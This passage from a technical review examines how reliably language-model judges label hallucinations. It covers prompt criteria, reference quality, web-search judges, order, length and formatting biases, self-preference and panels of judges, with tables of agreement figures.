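| Llama 3 8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Changing the prompt greatly changed GPT-5.4's labels but had very little effect on Claude Opus 4.7's. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, although the human labeller found hallucinations in only about half. Mistral's answers tend to be longer than the other models', so they contain more details that a short reference answer cannot support.

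Adding up the errors over the three answering models shows their direction.

| Judge | Sound answers flagged, of 499 | Hallucinated answers missed, of 401 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

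Under the faithfulness prompt, every judge made more false positives than misses, as expected when judges apply faithfulness to a test of factual correctness. With the other prompt, all seven judges made fewer false positives but missed more hallucinations, because they flagged fewer answers. The change was clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.4, which made 305 fewer false positives and 43 more misses. For Llama 3 8B, misses rose by more than false positives fell on two of the three sets of answers, and it missed about two thirds of all the hallucinations.

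For comparison, Valjakka and colleagues ran a model trained only to decide whether one text implies another, and it flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers. A strict faithfulness check would flag roughly that many when the references are a few words long, because a reference such as "Paris" implies almost nothing beyond itself.

### Separating the criterion from the wording

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and better organized than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a faithfulness prompt with the same step-by-step layout and a factual-correctness prompt of only a few lines. GPT-5 mini labelled all 900 answers under each of the four. These are the kappas:

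| | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts (95% interval 0.240 to 0.369) and by 0.434 with the step-by-step prompts. Adding steps to the factual-correctness prompt raised it by only 0.025, which could be chance, and adding them to the faithfulness prompt lowered it by about 0.10. A third version of the factual-correctness prompt, with extra rules for unusual cases, brought no consistent gain either. Someone writing a judge prompt can therefore get most of the improvement with a short definition that includes one sentence the faithfulness prompt lacks: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

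The two criteria also differ in the judge's use of its own knowledge, which the faithfulness prompts forbid and judging factual correctness requires. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

Valjakka and colleagues also looked for the cause in the answers. They took the 140 answers that two people had independently labelled as sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the part that answered the question, without adding or rewording anything. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48.4 words to 15.6.

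GPT-5 mini, using the short faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It stopped flagging 45 answers once they were shortened and started flagging 4 others. People had already judged the full answers free of hallucinations, so the deletions should not have removed any. Most likely, GPT-5 mini had been flagging harmless detail. One printed example correctly names *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel and then describes the plot.

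Some of the deleted details are less clearly harmless. Another printed example mentions an ancient statue-painting technique called "flesh-toning", which sounds invented, so the judge may have been right about a few of the answers that people had passed. Leftover extra detail may explain some of the 32 flags that remained, because the people who checked the shortened answers looked only at whether the main answer had survived.

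### Why a stronger judge does not solve the problem

Among the three OpenAI judges, the more capable models were worse at inferring what the researcher wanted from the faithfulness prompt. Agreement with the human labels fell from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini and again to GPT-5.4, the most capable of the three, on all three sets of answers. Under the factual-correctness prompt, both larger models did better than GPT-5 nano.

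A plausible reason is that GPT-5.4 followed its instructions more exactly and so flagged more of the true details that the reference lacked. If the instruction does not match what the researcher wants to measure, a judge that follows it more exactly produces worse labels for that purpose.

Claude Opus 4.7, also a leading model at the time, flagged only 84 sound answers under the same prompt. It seems to have interpreted the instruction more loosely, which happened to bring its verdicts closer to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differed. They also had no human labels for faithfulness, so their results cannot show which model followed the faithfulness prompt more accurately, and it might have been GPT-5.4.

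A judge model still needs some ability to apply the rule it is given. All seven judges passed six simple test cases for the factual-correctness prompt, including a correct answer with a true addition, but Llama 3 8B failed badly on the real answers. Passing a few easy examples therefore doesn't show that a judge can apply a rule reliably.

With the right prompt, the best judges came close to human agreement on some of the material. The human labellers' kappa was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.729 to 0.879. GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas within that interval on the answers by Llama and Gemma, but below it on those by Mistral. Small differences between the judges' kappas mean little, since GPT-5 mini's own kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811 when Valjakka and colleagues reran it with the same prompt on the same answers by Llama.

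Under either definition, the judges were less reliable on longer answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, the same three judges disagreed with the main human labeller on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more details outside the reference, and the judge has to check each one from memory. The limit on answer length had also cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and agreement was even lower on those.

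The study covers English questions with short reference answers, and the judged answers came from small models released in 2024. Most of the labels come from one person, who did not record how often the reference was insufficient and an outside source was needed. The original GPT-4 was not among the judges. The results therefore can't show how many of GPT-4's published labels are false positives. They do show that researchers need to know the prompt to tell what a set of labels measures.

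### Questions the judge cannot answer

Even with a clear definition, the judge still needs a way to establish what is true. In their small test with math questions, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's grading with and without a solution to work from. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgments without one, in 6 when it solved the problem and graded the answers in a single reply, and in 3 when it was given its own separate solution as a reference.

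Twenty judgments are too few to separate 6 failures from 3 with confidence, but the researchers found a reason for the remaining mistakes. When the prompt already contained the answers, GPT-4 often repeated the error from the answer it was grading in its own solution. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate request kept it from seeing the wrong answers while it worked. This helps only if GPT-4 can solve the problem.

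In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it cannot. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, and each pair took about an hour to write and check. One question gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects a company's accounts at the end of the year. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected 1,200 responses from six models, and had people label each response three times. A response with any mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of responses without a clear majority for correct or incorrect.

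Five of the six models then judged the responses under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with one written by a person. Every judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could split the results by whether its answer was correct. The table gives the kappas between the judges' labels and the human labels when the judge graded one response at a time.

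| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

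On questions that a judge could not answer, its labels were little better than chance without a human reference. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.16, and using its own answer as the reference did not help, because that answer was wrong. A human reference raised its kappa to 0.81. GPT-4o reached only 0.59 on easy questions, but this does not show that it judged hard questions better. The 0.81 has a margin of 0.13 either way, and kappa also changes with the share of incorrect responses, which is probably different on hard questions.

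These results fit the math test by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4's own solutions helped because it could solve many of the problems. They also fit JudgeBench, where GPT-4o judged answers about as accurately as it answered the same questions itself. This matters for about a third of the finance questions, because GPT-4o answered 68.1% correctly and had no way to recognize the right answer to the rest.

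A good reference can therefore help more than a better judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, could give better labels with human references than GPT-4o could without them. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of long financial tasks, provides a similar example for judging the quality of professional work. A detailed grading guide raised the correlation between a judge's scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. However, the judge without the guide had another disadvantage, since someone without financial training had written its prompt.

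### Wrong references

Writing references by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a model write them. The math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of these and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Anyone who used those references was unknowingly giving the judge false information on some questions.

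To measure the effect, the researchers tried several kinds of reference answer on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. The kappas are for all five judges together.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by people to be wrong | 0.21 |

A plausible but wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one. The judges often compared a correct response with the wrong reference, found a difference and marked the response as incorrect. In hallucination labelling, these errors are false positives. Machine-written references worked nearly as well as human ones after people had checked them (second row). This helps researchers with a small budget, because checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one.

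Sometimes a judge in this experiment identified the reference as wrong and graded the response correctly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior systematically in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four datasets, replaced each true reference with a false one, and tested whether the judge would still follow it. The true reference for one question about a goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

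For each question there were two answers, one that matched the true reference and one that matched the false reference. If the judge follows the swapped reference, it should accept the second and reject the first. Let $c_i^s$ be the answer to question $i$ that matches the swapped reference, and $c_i^o$ the answer that matches the original one. Over $N$ questions, the judge's accuracy with swapped references is

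$$\text{ACC}^s = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathbf{1}[\text{accepts } c_i^s] + \mathbf{1}[\text{rejects } c_i^o] \right)$$

A judge that ignored the reference and relied only on its own correct knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. The table gives percent accuracy on three of the datasets, first with the original references and then with random swaps. SciQ contains science questions, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time.

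| Judge | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 98.0 → 70.9 | 97.1 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 99.2 → 85.7 | 96.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 99.5 → 86.5 | 98.1 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.7 → 97.8 | 97.7 → 93.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.7 → 99.3 | 97.6 → 95.1 |

All these judges were nearly perfect with the original references, but with swapped references GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was no better than if it had rejected every answer. Accuracy fell most on answers that agreed with the swapped reference, because the judges often rejected those answers. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% on SciQ with them.

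Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges were bad at following instructions. They found questions where a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. The drop almost disappeared. The judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answer, so the drop came from the conflict between the reference and what they had learned in training. Swapping in famous people also caused larger drops than swapping in obscure ones, probably because the judges had stronger associations with famous names. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and writing more detailed instructions did not fix the problem.

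*Judging Against the Reference* describes the weakness as shared by all judges, and larger models without built-in reasoning did not reliably do better. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary version. Models that reason before answering seem to have largely overcome the weakness, at least for short questions with an explicit reference.

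In this experiment judges followed a wrong reference too rarely, while in the finance experiment they followed one too often. Familiarity with the subject probably explains the difference. The facts in SciQ appear many times in GPT-4o's training data, so it can override a false reference. It has no firm answer of its own to a difficult accounting problem, especially when the wrong reference includes a persuasive calculation. If this is right, a reference influences the judge most on subjects where the judge is least able to detect a mistake in it.

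Overriding a reference is a mistake when the judge is assessing faithfulness, but it is right when the judge is assessing factual correctness and the reference is false. In ordinary use, a judge that overrides references will correct some faulty ones, but it will also reject true ones that are newer than its training data. For example, if an office has changed hands since that data was collected, the judge may mark the current holder's name as a hallucination.

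### Judges with web search

A judge that can search the web need not rely only on an incomplete reference or its own memory. In HaluEval, ChatGPT was a better judge when the prompt included facts from Wikipedia, and search can supply such facts when nobody has collected them in advance.

Whether a cited paper exists is hard to judge from memory but easy to look up in a database. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 132 citations, 80 hallucinated and 52 real. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.24, and the kappa between DeepSeek and Gemini was 0.03. DeepSeek agreed reasonably well with the database-based labels, at 0.716. The real papers were difficult cases that an earlier version of the dataset had mislabelled, and "uncertain" counted as hallucinated, so the judges would probably agree more on ordinary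 citations. *HALLMARK* still concludes that these judges could not replace a database.

AI companies have adopted judges that search. OpenAI used one to assess the factual accuracy of GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's chart of errors in ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3. Some mistakes by the judge probably wouldn't erase a gap that large, provided that it made them about equally often on both models, but they might erase the difference of 0.2 percentage points between o3 and GPT-4o.

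*LLMpedia* (2026) reports a human check of a judge that uses outside evidence. A language model writes an encyclopedia from its own knowledge, and the judge then uses Wikipedia or selected web pages to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or, if the evidence can't settle it, "insufficient". Human experts reviewed a sample of these verdicts, including 30 based on web pages, ten of each kind. They agreed with 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts. They agreed less often with "refuted", mostly because it is hard to say whether a text contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. The two prompts in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues differed on this same distinction, which remains difficult even with more evidence.

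The check was easier to pass than a fully independent one. The experts saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have encouraged them to agree. They also saw only the passages the judge had used, so they could assess how it read the evidence but not whether the search had missed a better page. *LLMpedia* describes the overall totals as robust because individual disagreements largely cancel out. In the web sample, however, the experts' total for supported claims differed by 3 from the judge's count of 10, which is a large shift, though the sample is very small.

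Search also changes what the judge measures, because true background information in a summary no longer has to appear in the source to count as correct. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that on SciNews, a collection of summaries of scientific papers, human-written summaries scored below the average of five language models when the judge could use only the source. Their scores recovered when the judge could use outside knowledge. SciNews was the only dataset in the study where human summaries fell behind in this way, so the effect depends on how much background the writers add.

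Even a judge with search needs a rule for claims it cannot settle. *LLMpedia* reports 68.4% of claims as true and 30.5% as unverifiable, which leaves about 1% that the evidence contradicts. The model that wrote the encyclopedia therefore has a hallucination rate of about 1% if only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, or about 32% if unverifiable claims count too.

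## Experiments on the judge's biases

Even with the right definition and all the facts it needs, a judge can change its verdict because of something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers or a confident tone. To test for such a bias, researchers keep the content of the answers as constant as they can, change the irrelevant feature, and count how often the verdict changes. In most of these experiments, the judge chose the better of two answers rather than deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, so the results apply only indirectly to hallucination rates.

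### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects the judge's verdict. They ran GPT-3.5 twice on each opening question in MT-Bench to get pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. Its verdicts were consistent on 65% of the pairs. It favored whichever answer came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%. As judges, GPT-3.5 favored the first answer on 50% of the pairs and the first version of Claude on 75%.

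This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-3.5 with those of a much weaker model, LLaMA 13B, 98.8% of its verdicts were consistent. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on humanities questions to 86% on math and coding. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and GPT-4 often accepted incorrect answers in math.

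Running both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties, as in the MT-Bench agreement study, removes the advantage of coming first. But it doubles the cost, and about a third of these pairs would have been counted as ties because GPT-4 contradicted itself. Shuffling the order adds no cost and evens out the advantage over many pairs, although the bias still affects individual verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much and its agreement with people hardly changed.

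Position bias matters less for hallucination labels, because most labelling prompts contain only one answer. But if the judge must choose the more accurate of two answers and one model's answer always comes first, the bias can make that model seem to hallucinate less than it does.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested newer judges for twelve biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. To test for position bias, they moved the better answer from first place to second. For most of the other biases, a language model rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as confident wording to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. They then measured how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

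$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

The table gives this rate for six of the biases.

| Advantage given to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Greater length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
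| Citations or named authorities | 28.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Confident wording | 35.3% | 5.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| Specific details | 45.5% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-4. The other three judges in the table, all from 2025, did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even their rates probably exaggerate the effect of bias, because an undecided judge may change its verdict in either direction after any rewriting. Across all twelve biases and 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

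The selection of pairs may have had the opposite effect. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but it also removed any pairs that had fooled Gemini, which might have fooled other strong judges.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no information. GPT-4 preferred the longer version in 2 of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred it in 21. GPT-4 may have been less resistant to ordinary wordiness, because a repeated list is easy to notice. Length was still the largest of the twelve biases for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on JudgeBiasBench.

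Judges that favor long answers when comparing quality may still be harsher on them when labeling hallucinations. In the one controlled experiment on actual hallucination labels, GPT-5 mini with a faithfulness prompt flagged fewer sound answers after Valjakka and colleagues had shortened them. A preference for length therefore doesn't necessarily lead judges to overlook hallucinations in wordy models' outputs and so make the measured rate too low.

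### Authority, confidence and polish

Judges may also accept a false claim because of how the answer presents it. Zhou and colleagues give an example of authority bias in which an answer cites a made-up reference work to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Adding such citations to the worse answer reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 10.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. Invented numbers and technical terms had a similar effect. This matters for hallucination because fabricated details often look exactly like well-researched ones.

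Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so, which reversed between 5.9% and 11.6% of the three newer judges' correct verdicts. Because both answers changed, these figures do not separate a reward for confidence from a penalty for hedging. When labeling hallucinations, a judge that rewards confidence will miss false statements made without hesitation, while one that penalizes hedging may flag true statements that a model has qualified, making a cautious model seem to hallucinate more than it does.

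Attractive formatting, such as headings and bold type, was the most effective of the twelve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 22.1%. This bias would make measured hallucination rates too low, especially for models that format their answers well.

These findings are inferred from preferences between pairs of answers, and the human choices reflected general quality. The worse answer in a pair may have been unhelpful or incomplete without containing anything false. A judge that checks each claim against a document also has less reason to rely on tone or formatting than one that compares two whole answers. The biases could therefore affect hallucination labels less than they affect preferences, but these experiments do not measure the effect on labels.

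The closest evidence on how polish affects the original GPT-4's scores comes from a side experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who trained the small model LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 good conversations. GPT-4's average score for the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Some of the higher score was deserved, since the training taught the model to respond properly to questions, and its score on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.22 to 0.32. But GPT-4's score more than doubled with hardly any gain in general knowledge, so a general quality score from GPT-4 is a poor substitute for checking facts.

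Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a statistical remedy for sensitivity to formatting. They measure how much a judge's scores change when another model reformats the answers, then compress the scores and add random noise to limit how much reformatting is likely to change the result. The adjusted scores kept correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method discourages people from reading too much into small differences between models, but it can't identify which answers the judge got wrong. It works on numerical scores, so it would need adapting for a judge that only labels answers "hallucinated" or "sound".

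### Preference for the judge's own text

GPT-4 often judged answers written by GPT-4 or related models. In the MT-Bench study, it gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did. Claude gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to tell whether these differences were due to self-preference.

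In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether language models prefer their own text, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to those by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It also identified its own summary in a pair 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

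However, they did not measure which summaries were actually better, and a model that writes good summaries should often prefer its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore counts a judge's vote for its own summary as illegitimate self-preference only if judges from other model families prefer the competing summary.

Even an illegitimate vote may not be favoritism, because a judge that handles a question badly may simply fail to see which answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer $o_J$ was worse than a competing answer $o_R$, and found another model's answer $o_K$ that was also worse than $o_R$. If $s(a, b)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $a$ over $b$, the self-preference that remains is the average of

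$$s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

A positive value means that the judge favors its own bad answers more than other models' bad answers.

On the news summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 showed no such favoritism. It voted for its own worse summary with an average probability of 49.2% on one dataset and 47.2% on the other, compared with implied figures of about 67% and 70% for other models' worse summaries. The samples were small, at 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favors text by its own family, the GPT-4 summaries it rejected may have been unusually bad. It is also unclear whether the judge was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, because the results table lists GPT-4 but the description of the experiments mentions only GPT-4o.

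Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was uneven, and on TruthfulQA, the dataset closest to hallucination, three small judges still favored their own worse answers by 9 to 12 percentage points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that several leading models favor their own text even though they are good at recognizing quality. Having them score separate aspects of an answer reduced the bias.

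Newer judges give a mixed picture. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no verdicts, which resemble hallucination labels more than preferences do. The judge decided whether an output met a requirement, such as passing a particular software test, and a program determined the truth. Let $\mathcal{O}(J, G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly passes, and let $S$ be the set of models from other families. Their measure is

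$$\frac{\mathcal{O}(J, J)}{\dfrac{1}{|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{G \in S} \mathcal{O}(J, G)}$$

where 1 means no self-preference. For GPT-5 it was 20.15 on programming problems, so GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to pass a failure in its own code as one in an unrelated model's code. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, it was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53 that includes no bias at all.

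Shared mistakes may explain the programming result better than favoritism does. GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were 97% correct, and its own code probably failed mostly where it had misunderstood the task. The same misunderstanding would lead it to pass the code when judging. Weaker models make cruder errors, which are easier to catch.

The measured hallucination rate would be too low if the judge favored its own answers or lacked the facts to recognize their errors. A model that states a falsehood it learned in training will probably accept the same falsehood as a judge if it has no outside evidence. Hiding which model wrote an answer may stop the favoritism, but it can't supply the missing facts.

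Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, used GPT-5 both to write answers and to judge five methods for reducing hallucinations. A preference for its own writing could hardly have affected the comparison, because GPT-5 wrote the answers both with and without each method. Gaps in knowledge shared by the writer and the judge could still have affected it, as could a preference for longer or more specific answers. In all 100 trials of a method that added structured data to the prompt, GPT-5 rated the answer written with the method as better. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using one model in both roles, and they do not claim that an answer rated better is correct.

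There is good evidence that judges respond to labels saying who wrote a text. Panickssery and colleagues told GPT-4 which summary was its own, then swapped the labels. Its preference followed the label on one of the two news datasets but not clearly on the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with a task in which writing style could not reveal the author. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges scored the selections from 1 to 7.

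Without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, since at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion fell on two neighboring scores. The remaining eight favored their own selections by only 0.003 points on average.

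Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when told it was their own rather than another model's, whether or not that was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work it was told was its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work it was told was by others. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on research proposals, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. They did not test tasks with verifiable answers, so the effect on hallucination labels is unknown. Leaving out the author's name takes no extra work, and most labelling prompts already do so. The risk is greater in systems where a model checks and revises its own draft, because the prompt often identifies the draft as its own.

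*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on hallucination labels themselves. Nine models answered 1,719 requests about documents. Three of them, from different companies, also served as judges and labelled whether the document supported everything in each answer. The table gives the share of answers each judge flagged, averaged over the public and private halves of the test.

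| Answers by | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 26.2% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 26.8% | 15.1% |

On average, the judges flagged 17.1% of their own answers and 19.1% of the other two models' answers. Each judge and each writer counts equally in both averages, so differences in strictness and quality cancel out, leaving a self-preference of about 2 percentage points. Jacovi and colleagues report a mean increase of 3.23% in the scores that models gave themselves. Both figures are small compared with the difference in strictness between judges. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 12.7% when Gemini judged its answers and 26.2% when GPT-4o judged them itself.

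Tamber and colleagues found no clear self-preference when they compared three judges in FaithJudge, where the prompt includes summaries that people have already labelled. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself, labelling 29 of o3-mini's responses as hallucinated and 31 of its own. o3-mini ranked Gemini first. Perhaps the labelled examples reduced the effect of the judges' own biases.

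### Panels of judges

Combining judges from different companies may offset their individual biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared them with GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers matched a reference, and people labelled the same answers. The labels measure correctness rather than hallucination, so an answer with a false extra detail could still pass. The table gives the judges' kappas with the human labels on three sets of questions.

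| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about an eighth to a seventh as much, based on the prices of GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably the version tested. But each of the small models also beat GPT-4 by itself on Natural Questions, so most of the panel's lead there came from the individual models rather than from combining them. The panel was slightly better than its best member on two of the sets and slightly worse on the third.

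The prompt partly caused GPT-4's poor result. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own background knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. If a single judge performs poorly, it is therefore worth trying a better prompt before paying for a panel.

The panel made comparisons between models fairer. On multi-step questions from HotpotQA, the errors in its accuracy scores for the models had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as the only judge. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, every model that also served as a judge received its most inflated score when it judged its own answers. A panel limits the effect of this bias because that judge has only one of the three votes.

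Averaging dilutes self-preference in the same way. If one of three judges lowers its own model's hallucination rate by 3 percentage points, the average falls by only 1. In FACTS Grounding, all nine models came from the three companies that supplied the judges, so each model had one judge from its own company. A model from a fourth company would have no such judge, so it might look about a point worse than it should.

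A majority vote can also remove errors that the judges make independently. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, at least two of them will be wrong together on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of answers. But suppose that half of each judge's errors are on the same answers, because all three learned the same falsehood or misread the same kind of sentence. The panel will be wrong on all of these, which make up 5% of the total. On the other 95%, each judge is wrong with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and the panel's overall error rate is

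$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (3 \times 0.053^2 \times 0.947 + 0.053^3) \approx 5.8\%$$

Adding more judges that share the same errors could never bring the panel's error rate below 5%. The benefit of a panel therefore depends on how often real models make the same mistakes.

A majority vote can also fail to remove independent errors if they are too common. Jacovi and colleagues tested three judges on 402 human-labeled responses, about 13% of them hallucinated. Each judge missed many hallucinations, even with the best of seven prompts for that judge. The last row of the table shows what a majority vote would achieve if the judges' errors were independent.

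| Judge | Hallucinated responses missed | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Majority vote, if errors are independent | 42% | 3% |

The vote would remove most of the false positives but hardly any of the misses, because each judge misses hallucinations so often that the other two can't reliably outvote it. If 13% of responses were hallucinated, the vote would give a rate of about 10%. FACTS Grounding instead averages the three judges' rates, which would give about 17% at these error rates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the test with the same requests and updated judges.

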